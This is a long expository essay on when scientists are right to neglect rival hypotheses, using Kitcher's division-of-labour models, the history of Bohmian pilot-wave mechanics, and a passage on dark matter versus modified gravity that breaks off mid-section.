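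Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, develop Peirce's idea into a cost-benefit analysis of scientific ideas. They call their account "virtue-economic" because they judge an idea's promise by its theoretical virtues, such as explanatory power. Scientists using such an account can consider more than the probability that an idea is true. However, two physicists could both use it and still disagree about how much explanatory power is worth a year's work.

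### Thirty researchers and two hypotheses

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, but by 1804 chemists had abandoned the theory. Kitcher imagines that at noon one day in 1787 new evidence lowered its probability from 0.51 to 0.49, and every rational chemist immediately changed sides. Anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted some of them to change more slowly. Kitcher thinks it was no bad thing that Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston after the others had given up, though Priestley was probably being unreasonable. He also thinks it was good for geology that Alexander du Toit kept developing Wegener's theory of drifting continents in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that it required impossibly large forces.

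Du Toit looks wiser than Priestley in hindsight because only du Toit's side turned out to be right. Kitcher uses a simple model to work out how many such people a community should have. If *n* researchers work on a problem by a certain method, their chance of success is *P*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *P* is the chance of success with unlimited effort and *k* describes how quickly the chance approaches *P* as researchers are added. Kitcher's example is two methods of finding the structure of a molecule, but the formula can also illustrate a choice between rival hypotheses.

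Suppose there are 30 researchers, *k* is 0.1, and *P* is 0.6 for the favourite and 0.3 for its rival. At most one of the hypotheses can succeed, so the total chance of success is the sum of the two chances. If *n* researchers work on the favourite, it is:

0.6(1 − e^(−0.1*n*)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−0.1(30 − *n*)))

| Researchers on the favourite | Researchers on the rival | Total chance of success |
|---|---|---|
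| 30 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.68 |
| 18 | 12 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.70 |

The best split is 18 researchers on the favourite and 12 on the rival. If all thirty work on the favourite, the last one adds only 0.003 to its chance of success, while the first person to work on the rival would add 0.029. No division of labour can raise the total chance of success above 0.9, because there is a 0.1 chance that neither hypothesis would succeed even with unlimited effort. One reason could be that the catch-all hypothesis is true.

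In the same model, a community should sometimes neglect the rival. If it has only five researchers, all of them should work on the favourite. If it has 30, none should work on a rival whose *P* is below about 0.03.

The need for a large team can also make neglect reasonable. Kitcher's other formula describes work that achieves little until enough people have joined. If it takes *M* researchers to reach a hypothesis's full potential, the chance of success with a smaller number *n* is *P*(3*n*² − 2*n*³/*M*)/*M*². When *M* is 30, putting everyone on the favourite hypothesis gives a 0.6 chance of success, and splitting them 18 to 12 gives 0.49. The formula suits projects such as building a particle detector, which is of little use half-finished, better than it suits theory, where one person can often explore an odd idea alone.

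Kitcher also considers the harm of backing the wrong theory. Suppose one of two theories is true, with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains *u*₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses *u*₁. If the community splits, it has a probability *p* of settling the question, and settling it is worth *u*₂. Splitting is better when *pu*₂ is greater than (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁. If *p* is 0.5 and *u*₂ is 80% of *u*₁, the community should split when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but not when they are 0.9 and 0.1. The case for supporting a rival therefore gets weaker as evidence against it accumulates.

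### What credit can and can't do

If each of the 30 researchers chooses the hypothesis more likely to succeed, they will all choose the same one. Each choice makes sense on its own, but together they reduce the chance of success from 0.71 to 0.57.

Peirce remarked that the economics of research are entirely different when the aim is personal distinction. Kitcher thinks the desire for distinction can be an advantage. Suppose there is a prize for solving the problem, and everyone working on the successful hypothesis is equally likely to win it. If all 30 work on the favourite, each has a 1.9% chance of the prize. Someone who moved to the rival would have a 2.9% chance, because nobody else would be working on it. People keep moving until 24 are working on the favourite and six on the rival, when nobody can gain by switching. The total chance of success is then 0.68, which is most of the way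 to the best possible result.

Michael Strevens uses a similar idea to explain science's priority rule, which gives credit to the first person to make a discovery and little to anyone else, however close they were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he treats the rule as a way to allocate resources among research programmes for society's benefit. He thinks it works especially well when a second success would add little to the first.

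But prizes do not help when a hypothesis needs several people before it can make progress. Suppose, using Kitcher's other formula, that each hypothesis needs 12 researchers to reach its full potential. An 18 to 12 split would then give a total chance of success of 0.9, compared with 0.6 if everyone worked on the favourite. But a researcher who switched from the favourite on their own would reduce their chance of the prize from 2% to 0.6%, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is to have laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once. In this example, a group of five would be large enough for its members to benefit from moving.

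Credit in real science is also less concentrated than in the model. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* finds that teams that lose races to publish in structural biology are less likely to publish in top journals, but receive only 21% fewer citations than the winners. Sharing credit this way weakens the incentive to leave a crowded field. If everyone on a successful hypothesis received at least 79% of the winner's credit, each of the 30 researchers on the favourite could expect about 0.45 of a full prize, compared with 0.03 for someone working alone on the rival. This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, since the losers of these races had usually done much the same work as the winners.

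Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, criticise the priority rule on different grounds, arguing that the way news spreads through a scientific community casts doubt on whether the rule divides labour well and rewards people fairly. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, drop the assumption that researchers choose from a fixed list of programmes, and find that mavericks make their more conventional colleagues more productive. None of these models can direct researchers to a hypothesis they have never encountered.

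### The case for ignoring most hypotheses

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Privileging the Hypothesis* that merely considering a hypothesis can give it more attention than the evidence justifies. He imagines a murder in a city of a million people, with no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective suggests considering whether Mortimer Snodgrass did it. The detective isn't accusing Snodgrass, but has no more reason to name him than anyone else in the city.

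Yudkowsky measures how much evidence the detective has skipped. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. If a diamond is in one of a billion boxes, it takes about 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes, and only about four more to have better than even odds of picking the right one. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to find the few possibilities worth considering, and someone who names a hypothesis without evidence has skipped that step.

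He also thinks people treat any hypothesis they are discussing as a serious contender. Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy as a suspect, and only one of the three suspects, Snodgrass, has brown hair. A witness then reports that the killer had brown hair, and the police conclude that Snodgrass did it. But if 300,000 people in the city have brown hair, the report has only raised the probability that he did it from one in a million to one in 300,000.

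This is a strong argument for neglect, because there are far more possible physical theories than people in any city, and most of them deserve no attention. But physicists may need less evidence than Yudkowsky's numbers imply before they look at an idea. Peirce pointed out that scientists would never have made any progress by guessing at random, yet they have often found a good hypothesis after only a few attempts. A proposal from someone who knows the field has usually survived a good deal of sifting already. Similarly, one of Yudkowsky's readers points out that an old tradition about where Troy stood is a reason to dig there first.

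The argument is also hard to apply fairly. Yudkowsky uses it against versions of quantum mechanics in which a measurement has only one outcome, which he believes physicists take seriously because of a historical accident. He prefers the many-worlds theory, in which every possible outcome happens. Another reader replied that he was privileging many-worlds over David Bohm's version of pilot-wave theory. Both sides can make this accusation, and it does not settle which theory has more evidence.

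Unlike Snodgrass, some hypotheses have evidence in their favor but nobody investigating them. Suppose the alley had a locked gate, only ten people had keys, and the detectives are investigating all of them except Helen. The evidence that reduced a million suspects to ten applies equally to her, so leaving her out privileges the other nine without justification. Before 1919, physicists similarly neglected the version of Nordström's theory of gravity with a small mass. If the mass was small enough, this version fitted the evidence as well as the massless one they did study.

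Yudkowsky's rule also creates a problem for hypotheses that nobody has developed. Physicists may need to work out what a hypothesis predicts before they can tell whether existing evidence supports it, and that work already takes attention. It therefore makes sense to ask for more evidence when an investigation needs more time or money, so a plausible argument might justify an afternoon of calculation but not a new telescope.

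### Telling reasonable neglect from unreasonable neglect

Four questions help to judge whether scientists were right to leave a hypothesis alone.

| Question | Neglect is easier to defend if | Neglect is harder to defend if |
|---|---|---|
| How much support did it already have? | Nothing favoured it over countless other possibilities | It fitted the evidence about as well as hypotheses that people were testing |
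| What would a test have cost? | It needed new instruments or years of work by a large team | Someone could have tested it with existing data or equipment |
| How valuable was the answer? | Little else depended on it | Either result would have changed what scientists believed or did next |
| What reason did people give? | The reason concerned the hypothesis, such as a failed prediction | The reason concerned the researcher, such as embarrassment or damage to a career |

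Scientists have to weigh the answers to the first three questions together. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 may be worth a week's work if a great deal depends on it, while one with a probability of 0.3 may not be worth a billion dollars. They also have to consider what else the same people could have done, and whether all researchers ignored the hypothesis or only most of them. In the example with 30 researchers, it would be right for 18 of them to ignore the rival, but not for all 30.

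Reasons that concern the researcher are sometimes relevant. If someone has faked results before, we have good reason to distrust their data, but their record has no bearing on a prediction that anyone can check. A young physicist who avoids a disreputable hypothesis to protect their career may be making a sensible decision, but that decision is not evidence that the hypothesis is false. If everyone makes the same decision, nobody will find out whether it is.

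By these standards, most physicists had good reason to leave the emission theory of light alone after 1850, since its rival had much better support and repairing it could have taken years. It is harder to defend that nobody tried, if the reason was the lack of interest that Duhem blamed. But neglecting a hypothesis for a bad reason can still be the right decision, depending on what people could have known at the time about its support, the work it needed and its likely value.

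## Was the pilot-wave version of quantum mechanics refuted or passed over?

Quantum mechanics predicts the behaviour of atoms, electrons and light extremely well, but physicists do not agree on what it describes. They calculate with a wave function, ψ, which changes over time according to an equation Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. The square of its magnitude, |ψ|², gives the probability of finding a particle at each place. According to the Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, an electron usually has no definite position until someone measures it. On this view, the measurement makes the wave function "collapse" to a single result.

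In 1927 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a rival theory in which an electron always has a position and the wave guides its motion. The American physicist David Bohm improved this pilot-wave theory in 1952, and many people now call it Bohmian mechanics. It makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics for every feasible experiment, yet few physicists have worked on it.

### How a wave can guide a particle

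The theory has two laws. Schrödinger's equation governs the wave function, as in the standard theory, except that the wave function never collapses. The second law, the guiding equation, gives the particle's velocity:

*v* = (ħ/*m*) Im(∇ψ/ψ)

Here *m* is the particle's mass, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ∇ψ is the rate at which ψ changes with position, and Im means the imaginary part, since ψ takes complex values. For a travelling wave e^(*ikx*), the ratio ∇ψ/ψ is *ik*, so the particle moves at ħ*k*/*m*, its ordinary momentum divided by its mass. For a wave that only decays with distance, e^(−κ*x*), the ratio is −κ, which has no imaginary part, so the particle stands still.

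To get the standard predictions, the theory needs one more assumption. If someone repeats an experiment many times, the particles' starting positions must vary from run to run in proportion to |ψ|². They then remain in that proportion, for the following reasons:

1. Schrödinger's equation implies that ∂|ψ|²/∂*t* = −∇·**j**, where **j** = (ħ/*m*) Im(ψ*∇ψ) is the flow of probability.
2. Dividing **j** by |ψ|² gives (ħ/*m*) Im(∇ψ/ψ), which is the guiding velocity. Therefore **j** = |ψ|²**v**.
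3. A crowd of particles with density ρ and velocity **v** obeys ∂ρ/∂*t* = −∇·(ρ**v**), because particles can leave a region only by crossing its boundary.
4. The densities ρ and |ψ|² therefore obey the same equation, so if they are equal at one time they stay equal.

This covers measurements of position. It also extends to other measurements, because instruments record their results in the position of something, such as a pointer. Bohm proved that the two theories give the same probabilities for any result recorded this way (Loewer 1998, *Copenhagen versus Bohmian Interpretations of Quantum Theory*).

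The theories give different accounts of the same result in the two-slit experiment. Electrons pass one at a time through a barrier with two slits, and the spots they leave on a screen build up into light and dark bands. In the pilot-wave account, each electron goes through one slit while the wave goes through both. The two parts of the wave overlap beyond the slits, and under the guiding equation the electrons move away from the dark bands. If the arrangement is symmetrical, an electron on the centre line would have no sideways velocity, so no electron crosses the line. Every electron that lands in the upper half of the screen therefore came through the upper slit. Closing the lower slit would change the wave, and therefore the paths of electrons that go through the upper slit.

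*Relativistic Bohmian trajectories of photons via weak measurements* recounts how experimenters reconstructed pilot-wave paths for photons by disturbing each photon very little and averaging over many. But standard quantum mechanics predicts the same averages, so the reconstruction does not show that any photon followed such a path.

### Pauli's objection and von Neumann's proof

De Broglie presented his theory to most of the founders of quantum mechanics at the Solvay conference in Brussels in October 1927. Wolfgang Pauli objected with the example of a particle that collides with a rotating body. Physicists who measure the body's energy after the collision find one definite value, but in Pauli's calculation the wave function remained a mixture of all the possible energies, and the body's motion never settled down.

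The problem came from treating the incoming wave as endless. A real wave has a limited length, and after the collision it splits into separate packets, one for each possible energy. The packets move apart, the particle ends up in one of them, and the others stop affecting it. De Broglie replied partly along these lines but convinced nobody, and by the following year he had given up the theory. The physicist Euan Squires argued in *Whatever happened to Bohm?* (Times Higher Education, 1995) that de Broglie could have answered Pauli simply by starting from the requirement that his theory match quantum mechanics for all measurements of position.

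In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what looked like a proof that no such theory could work. He considered "hidden variables", extra facts about a particle that would fix the result of every measurement in advance. He assumed that the average of a sum of two quantities always equals the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure both at once. In a state where hidden variables fix every result, each average is the result, so the result for the sum would have to equal the sum of the two results.

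An electron's spin shows why individual measurement results can't add the way their averages do. In suitable units, measuring the spin along *x* or *y* always gives +1 or −1. The spin along the diagonal between them corresponds to (*x* + *y*)/√2, so if individual results had to add, measuring it would give 1.41, 0 or −1.41. In fact it also always gives +1 or −1. Von Neumann's assumption that individual results add therefore does exclude hidden variables, but it is unreasonable because the three measurements need three different arrangements of the apparatus. Quantum mechanics implies that the averages add over many runs, which doesn't require the individual results to add.

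Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, pointed out this gap in 1935. Her essay appeared in a small philosophical journal, and almost no physicists noticed it. She thought quantum mechanics needed no hidden variables, so she was not trying to defend de Broglie's theory. John Bell, a physicist from Northern Ireland, independently made the same criticism in a paper published in 1966. The philosopher Jeffrey Bub has since argued that von Neumann meant to prove something narrower. On either reading, the proof does not rule out pilot-wave theory. Loewer notes that such theorems treat every measurable quantity as a property the particle already has, whereas in Bohm's theory a particle has a position, and most other "measured" values arise from its interaction with the instrument.

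It is hard to say how much harm von Neumann's proof did. Loewer thinks the general belief in such proofs may partly explain why physicists ignored Bohm. That belief can't explain why they ignored de Broglie, who had given up on the pilot-wave theory four years before von Neumann's book appeared.

### What happened to Bohm

Bohm developed his version at Princeton in 1951. He had refused to testify before a congressional committee looking for communists, and although a court acquitted him of contempt, the university did not keep him. Physics World's *Experiment that may or may not disprove Bohmian mechanics* says Princeton fired him for alleged communist sympathies. When his two papers appeared in January 1952, he was in São Paulo and American officials had taken his passport, so he could not easily travel to defend the papers.

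Bohm's papers applied the theory to the measuring instrument as well as the particle, which dealt with Pauli's objection. Bell later wrote that "in 1952 I saw the impossible done". Some of the founders of quantum mechanics responded with arguments. Pauli admitted to Bohm in a letter that he no longer saw a logical contradiction, but objected that the hidden positions had no consequences anyone could check. Heisenberg called the theory an "exact repetition in a different language" of the standard one (Cairns 2021, *Contingent and Inevitable Elements of Quantum Mechanics*). Einstein, who disliked the Copenhagen interpretation, found Bohm's alternative "too cheap". He also complained that it left a particle in a closed box standing still, when it ought to bounce back and forth. Bohm replied that opening the box to measure the particle changes the wave, which then sets the particle moving at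 a speed that agrees with quantum mechanics.

The best-known dismissal is much less certain to have happened. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, supposedly told a seminar that "if we cannot disprove Bohm, then we must agree to ignore him". The source is the physicist Max Dresden, who told the story to Bohm's biographer F. David Peat decades later. Dresden's account is better evidence of how he remembered the mood than of what Oppenheimer said.

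Most people did ignore Bohm, whatever Oppenheimer said. Loewer found it difficult to name philosophers of physics who mentioned the theory before the early 1990s, and some in the field published claims to which the theory is a counterexample. He suggests several reasons for the neglect, including Bohm's reputation for dabbling in mysticism.

Historians also point to changes in American physics after the Second World War. The government put a great deal of money into the subject and philosophical questions went "on the back burner", according to *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American*. The historian David Kaiser, who studied how quantum mechanics was taught in this period, argues that as classes grew, professors replaced discussions and essay questions about what the theory meant with calculations that were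 quicker to teach and mark. This helps to explain why young physicists seldom heard of any alternative, but it does not explain how the pilot-wave theory was received in 1927 or why the Copenhagen view was the one that remained in the textbooks.

Bohm's politics can't be the whole explanation either, because Hugh Everett had no political trouble and fared little better. In 1957 Everett, also at Princeton, proposed the many-worlds theory, in which the wave function splits into branches instead of collapsing. His supervisor had him cut his thesis heavily, Bohr's circle rejected the idea, and Everett had already left for military research. Few physicists discussed his theory until Bryce DeWitt began promoting it in 1970. Bohm's exile probably made things worse for him, but physicists at the time had little interest in any alternative.

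### Could the pilot wave have become the orthodox view?

The physicist and philosopher Cushing (1992), in *Historical Contingency and Theory Selection in Science*, argued that the order of events can decide which of several observationally equivalent and unrefuted theories scientists adopt. His main example was quantum mechanics, and in a 1994 book he worked out an alternative history for it. In that history, physicists might have adopted the pilot-wave theory if de Broglie had answered Pauli's objections and someone had discovered Bell's theorem in the 1920s. They would then have had little reason to give it up for the obscurities of the Copenhagen interpretation.

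Bell's theorem, published in 1964, concerns pairs of particles that have interacted and then moved far apart. It shows that a theory cannot reproduce all the statistics that quantum mechanics predicts for these pairs if its influences travel only from place to place and no faster than light. In pilot-wave theory, the wave function of two particles depends on both of their positions, so the velocity of one can depend on where the other is at that moment. Critics treated this nonlocality as a decisive fault. If they had known Bell's theorem, they would have realised that the collapse of the wave function is nonlocal too.

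The first change Cushing needs is plausible, since answering Pauli's objection required no new mathematics. It could also have led to the second, which looks like a lot to ask on its own. Bell said he found his theorem because Bohm's theory had made him wonder whether every theory with the same predictions must be nonlocal. If a few people had kept working on de Broglie's theory after 1927, one of them might have asked the same question decades earlier.

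It is less clear that the theory would have kept its lead. Squires imagined that physicists had adopted Bohm's theory first, and asked how long they would have taken to notice that they could predict every experiment without calculating any particle paths. They might then have dropped the paths, much as they dropped Lorentz's undetectable ether. Cairns adds that Cushing's thesis applies only to the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Both theories use Schrödinger's equation, so physicists would have designed the same transistors in either history.

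In his 2008 essay *If Many-Worlds Had Come First*, Yudkowsky imagines that physicists already accept Everett's many-worlds theory when somebody suggests that all but one of the branches vanish whenever anyone makes a measurement. They reject this at once, because collapse would be the only fundamental law that was random, discontinuous and faster than light. The argument has the same form as Cushing's, but a different theory wins. If both stories are plausible, the Copenhagen interpretation benefited from coming first, but we can't tell from them which rival would have replaced it.

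In *QM doesn't rule OK* (1998), a Times Higher Education review of a later textbook by Cushing, the physicist Anthony Leggett suggested a simpler explanation, that most physicists lack interest in Bohm's theory largely because its modern versions guarantee the same predictions as the standard theory. On Peirce's rule this would be a good reason, since no test could be worth the effort. However, the Copenhagen interpretation adds no predictions to the bare mathematics either. A physicist who cares only about predictions has no reason to switch from whichever interpretation came first, so Leggett's explanation is compatible with Cushing's and to some extent supports it.

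### The case against the theory on its merits

Nonlocality is a poor reason to prefer the Copenhagen interpretation, but it does make pilot-wave theory hard to reconcile with relativity. The guiding equation makes one particle's velocity depend on where distant particles are at the same moment, and in relativity different observers disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Pilot-wave theorists usually suppose that one observer's answer is right, although no experiment could reveal which. Loewer thinks most other theories that try to describe an objective quantum world also conflict with relativity, though a version of many-worlds does not.

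The theory was also slow to cover particles moving close to the speed of light. Paul Dirac produced a relativistic equation for the electron in 1928, less than a year after Pauli had pointed out the need for one. Bohm promised in 1952 that a pilot-wave account could do the same, but according to Cairns, that account did not begin to emerge until 1987. The theory may be harder to extend, but most of the world's theoretical physicists worked on the standard theory and only a handful on Bohm's, so nobody can say how much of the delay was due to the theory itself.

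Critics have also doubted that a theory of permanent particles could account for modern field theory, in which particles appear and disappear. *A Simple Understanding of Quantum Electrodynamics Using Bohmian Trajectories* calls this difficulty largely semantic. It gives paths only to electrons and treats the creation or destruction of a photon as an exchange of energy between matter and the electromagnetic field. The paper applies this approach to experiments on light in cavities, which falls far short of covering all of particle physics.

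The paths may be surplus by Norton's reasoning, since standard quantum mechanics does without them. Bohm's defenders answer that the paths help explain why measurements have definite outcomes. If Schrödinger's equation applies to everything, a cat whose life depends on one atom ends up in a state that is neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. The Copenhagen interpretation avoids this by having measurements collapse the wave function, but it does not define exactly what counts as a measurement. In Bohm's theory the cat's particles always have positions, which determine whether it is alive.

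Loewer concluded that Bohm's theory beats the Copenhagen interpretation "hands down". Leggett disagreed. He thought measurement was as serious a difficulty for Bohm as for anyone else, though he did not have room to explain why. Both pointed out that there are other candidates. These include many-worlds and theories in which wave functions collapse spontaneously, without a measurement. Showing that Bohm's theory is better than Copenhagen would therefore not be enough to establish it.

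### What physicists believe now

In 2025 *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and also invited people attending a centenary conference. More than 1,100 replied. Scientific American gives their favourite interpretations:

| Interpretation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Information-based (the theory describes what people know, not the world itself) | 17% |
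| Many-worlds | 15% |
| Pilot-wave | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
| Relational (quantum states describe relationships between systems) | 4% |

People with a strong interest in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Even so, only 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct, while the rest considered it adequate or useful. Among those who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of quantum mechanics, only 20% chose Copenhagen. Asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 31% said yes, 14% said no, as pilot-wave theory implies, and 48% called the question meaningless. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) compares answers by career stage and finds similar diversity in every generation, so the old view is not simply disappearing as its supporters retire.

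Pilot-wave theory is no longer unknown, though the 7% of respondents who favour it are only about 80 people. The survey asked which interpretation people favour, and someone can favour a theory without working on it. Almost half of respondents thought physics departments give too little attention to such questions, while 5% thought they give too much.

### A speed measured where nothing should move

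Cushing wondered whether the theories might differ over how long a particle spends inside a barrier. Squires replied in 1995 that attempts to distinguish them by tunnelling times were "doomed to fail", and Loewer thought the worry groundless. *Energy–speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics* (Sharoglazova, Puplauskis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports such an attempt by experimenters at the University of Twente in the Netherlands.

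The experiment used laser light in a thin cavity, where photons behave like particles with mass moving in a plane. The light travels along a channel until it meets a step that it doesn't have enough energy to climb. An ordinary particle would bounce back, but the wave extends a little way past the step, dying away with distance *x* as e^(−κ*x*). A second channel begins at the step and runs close enough beside the first for light to leak across.

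The experimenters used this leakage as a clock. If light leaks at a rate *J*, the share in the second channel after a short time *t* is about (*Jt*)². Light moving at speed *v* takes a time *x*/*v* to travel a distance *x*, so the share at that distance should be about (*Jx*/*v*)². If the share is 1%, for example, *Jx*/*v* is about 0.1. The experimenters knew *J* from a separate calibration, so they could work out *v*.

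When the light had enough energy to climb the step, this speed agreed with the guiding equation. When it had too little energy, the method still gave speeds of thousands of kilometres per second. But the guiding equation gives a velocity of zero for a wave of the form e^(−κ*x*), and a separate measurement based on interference also put that velocity close to zero. On the experimenters' interpretation, the particles are moving very fast where Bohm's theory has them standing still.

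Defenders of the theory quickly replied. The abstract of Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet's *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* (2025) is, in full, "No, it does not." They point out that the experimenters measured the amount of light at each place, which is |ψ|², and that both theories predict the same |ψ|². They also explain the growing share in the second channel differently. The wave is a sum of two patterns that cancel there at the step. Past the step, one pattern decays faster than the other, so they cancel less completely with distance and the share grows. If their decay rates differ by 2δ, the share is about (δ*x*)². Reading this as (*Jx*/*v*)² gives a "speed" of *J*/δ, but δ only describes the shape of the wave. Ye's *The measured speed in the evanescent regime reflects the spatial decay* (2025) likewise concludes that the measured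 speed does not describe particle motion.

The replies varied in quality. Drezet and colleagues calculate that light escaping from the cavity gives the particles a velocity of about 30 kilometres per second, far below the measured 2,000 or so. Hrvoje Nikolić changed the velocity formula. Sienicki and Sienicki (2025), in *Critical Reflections on "Overcoming a Challenge for Bohmian Mechanics" by H. Nikolić*, criticised this change as partly circular and "a tactical fix". Di Matteo and Mazzoli (2025), in *The energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics?*, kept the formula and argued that the experimenters had left out the particles' sideways motion between the channels.

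In their response *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (2025, later revised), Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis accept that Bohm's theory predicts the right amount of light everywhere. They challenge the guiding equation, which is a separate assumption because other laws of motion would produce the same |ψ|². They ask why a clock that works when the light can climb the step should fail when the light can't, and they want an answer that doesn't assume the guiding equation.

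The clock works only if the time light takes to cross between the channels depends on the coupling between them and not on the wave's motion along them. In *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region*, Beck, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) calculate that this assumption fails past a potential step higher than the particle's energy, because the motions across and along the channels become too entangled. They find that it fails in standard quantum mechanics as well as in Bohm's theory. Klaers and colleagues respond that, at short distances, the share of light in the second channel grows by exactly the same formula in the allowed and forbidden regions, and that the corrections due to the coupling are also the same size.

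They also built a pilot-wave model for a simple step with one channel. Particles cross the step at the measured speed and turn back at random depths, so the two streams cancel. The model gives exactly the same |ψ|² as Bohm's theory. It shows that particles could be moving this fast, but it also weakens the experimenters' case. If particles at rest and particles moving at thousands of kilometres per second would produce the same pattern of light, the pattern can't be used to tell which is right. Telling them apart requires the assumption that the leakage is still a clock. A matching formula doesn't establish that assumption, because two decaying patterns produce the same formula without any clock.

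A second check by Klaers and colleagues used a formula for the average time that particles spend past the step. Beck and colleagues objected that the formula averages over every particle that arrives, including those that bounce back at once, while the experimenters had compared it with a time for only the particles that get in. Klaers and colleagues accept the distinction but say the two times are close enough over much of the range for a rough comparison.

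*Nature* has published a reply by Drezet and his colleagues, and in June 2026 Physics World found neither side persuaded. The defenders have the stronger argument so far. Foucault's result contradicted a prediction of Newton's whole system, whereas both sides here agree that the amount of light is what Bohm's theory predicts.

### A verdict for each period

| Period | What stood against the theory | What happened to it |
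|---|---|---|
| 1927–1931 | Pauli's example of a collision | Physicists argued against it. The objection had an answer, but de Broglie gave up and nobody took over |
| 1932–1951 | Von Neumann's proof | Many thought it refuted, wrongly, and ignored Hermann, who had found the gap |
| 1952 to about 1990 | No new predictions, nonlocality, slow progress with relativity | A few physicists argued against it in the early years, and most ignored it afterwards |
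| Since about 1990 | Relativity and field theory, apparently surplus paths, the disputed tunnelling speed | A small group develops it and critics answer them. No experiment has refuted it |

Experiments based on Bell's theorem have refuted theories in which hidden variables fix the results and all influences are local. Einstein had hoped for something like that. People still sometimes cite these experiments against Bohm's theory, but they don't refute it, because it was never local.

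Most individual physicists after 1952 had a reasonable excuse for leaving Bohm's theory alone, because it predicted nothing new and they had other work to do. It is much harder to justify almost all of them doing so. The theory fitted the evidence as well as the standard one, and a theorist could explore it with pencil and paper. Max Born's book had taught Bell that hidden variables were impossible, and Bell had to find the theory for himself in Bohm's papers. He later asked why Born had not mentioned the pilot wave, "if only to point out what was wrong with it".

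## Why did dark matter displace modified gravity, and has the alternative since been tested?

Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than Newton's law of gravity predicts from the visible matter. Physicists can keep the law and suppose that galaxies contain a great deal of matter that gives off no light (dark matter), or they can change the law and suppose that nearly all the matter is visible. Astronomers had faced the same choice over the orbit of Uranus, which turned out to be disturbed by an unseen planet, and the orbit of Mercury, which required a new law of gravity.

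Nearly all physicists chose dark matter. In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law of gravity instead, and a small group has worked on his theory ever since. Unlike pilot-wave theory, his theory makes different predictions from its main rival, and astronomers are now testing one of them on pairs of stars near the Sun.

### One galaxy, two explanations

A star moving at speed *v* in a circular orbit of radius *r* has an acceleration of *v*²/*r*. Far from a galaxy's centre, Newton's law gives that acceleration as *GM*/*r*², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the galaxy's mass, so *v* = √(*GM*/*r*). For a galaxy with 6 × 10¹⁰ solar masses of stars and gas, the speed should be about 92 km/s at 100,000 light years from the centre and 46 km/s at 400,000. In real galaxies, the speed stays roughly constant far beyond most of the visible matter.

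Suppose the orbital speed in this galaxy levels off at 176 km/s. If Newton's law is right, the mass inside radius *r* must be *v*²*r*/*G*, or 2.2 × 10¹¹ solar masses at 100,000 light years and 8.8 × 10¹¹ at 400,000. The stars and gas would then be 27% of the mass inside the smaller radius and 7% inside the larger one, and the rest would be a halo of dark matter.

Milgrom proposed that Newton's law fails at accelerations below a new constant, *a*₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². At that rate, something starting from rest would take about 260 years to reach one metre per second. Well above *a*₀, Newton's law holds. Well below it, the actual acceleration is √(*g a*₀), where *g* is the acceleration Newton's law predicts from the visible matter. The constant speeds follow in four steps:

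1. Far from the centre, *g* = *GM*/*r*².
2. The actual acceleration is therefore √(*GMa*₀)/*r*.
3. For a circular orbit, this must equal *v*²/*r*.
4. The radius cancels, leaving *v*² = √(*GMa*₀), or *v*⁴ = *GMa*₀.

For the example galaxy, *GMa*₀ is about 9.6 × 10²⁰ in metres and seconds, and its fourth root is 176 km/s. No dark matter is needed, and the speed no longer depends on distance. In Milgrom's theory, modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), the speed depends on the visible mass, so stars in a galaxy with a sixteenth of the mass should orbit at half the speed, 88 km/s.

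Both explanations fit this galaxy, so its rotation can't decide between them. They differ about other things, though, so the tie is transient.

### Why physicists pursued dark matter

Astronomers were slow to believe in dark matter too. Antoniou's *Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?* (2025) recounts how Fritz Zwicky found in 1933 that galaxies in the Coma cluster were moving too fast for its visible mass. He concluded that the cluster contained about 400 times as much dark matter as visible matter, but other astronomers mostly blamed measurement errors. When radio astronomers found constant rotation speeds in galaxies in the early 1970s, many colleagues blamed the telescopes. Opinion shifted further in 1980, when Vera Rubin and her colleagues published precise measurements of 21 spiral galaxies that all showed the same pattern.

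By then dark matter had solved a second problem. In computer simulations, spinning discs of stars lost their shape as the stars moved from nearly circular orbits to long, narrow ones, but real spiral galaxies have kept their discs for billions of years. Jeremiah Ostriker and James Peebles showed in 1973 that a massive halo would keep a disc stable, although they expected the halo to consist of faint ordinary stars.

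Antoniou points out that physicists in the early 1980s had two working hypotheses, not two finished theories, and had to decide which to pursue. He argues that dark matter did better on three criteria: how many problems it could solve, how easily it fitted with established theories, and whether anyone could test it independently.

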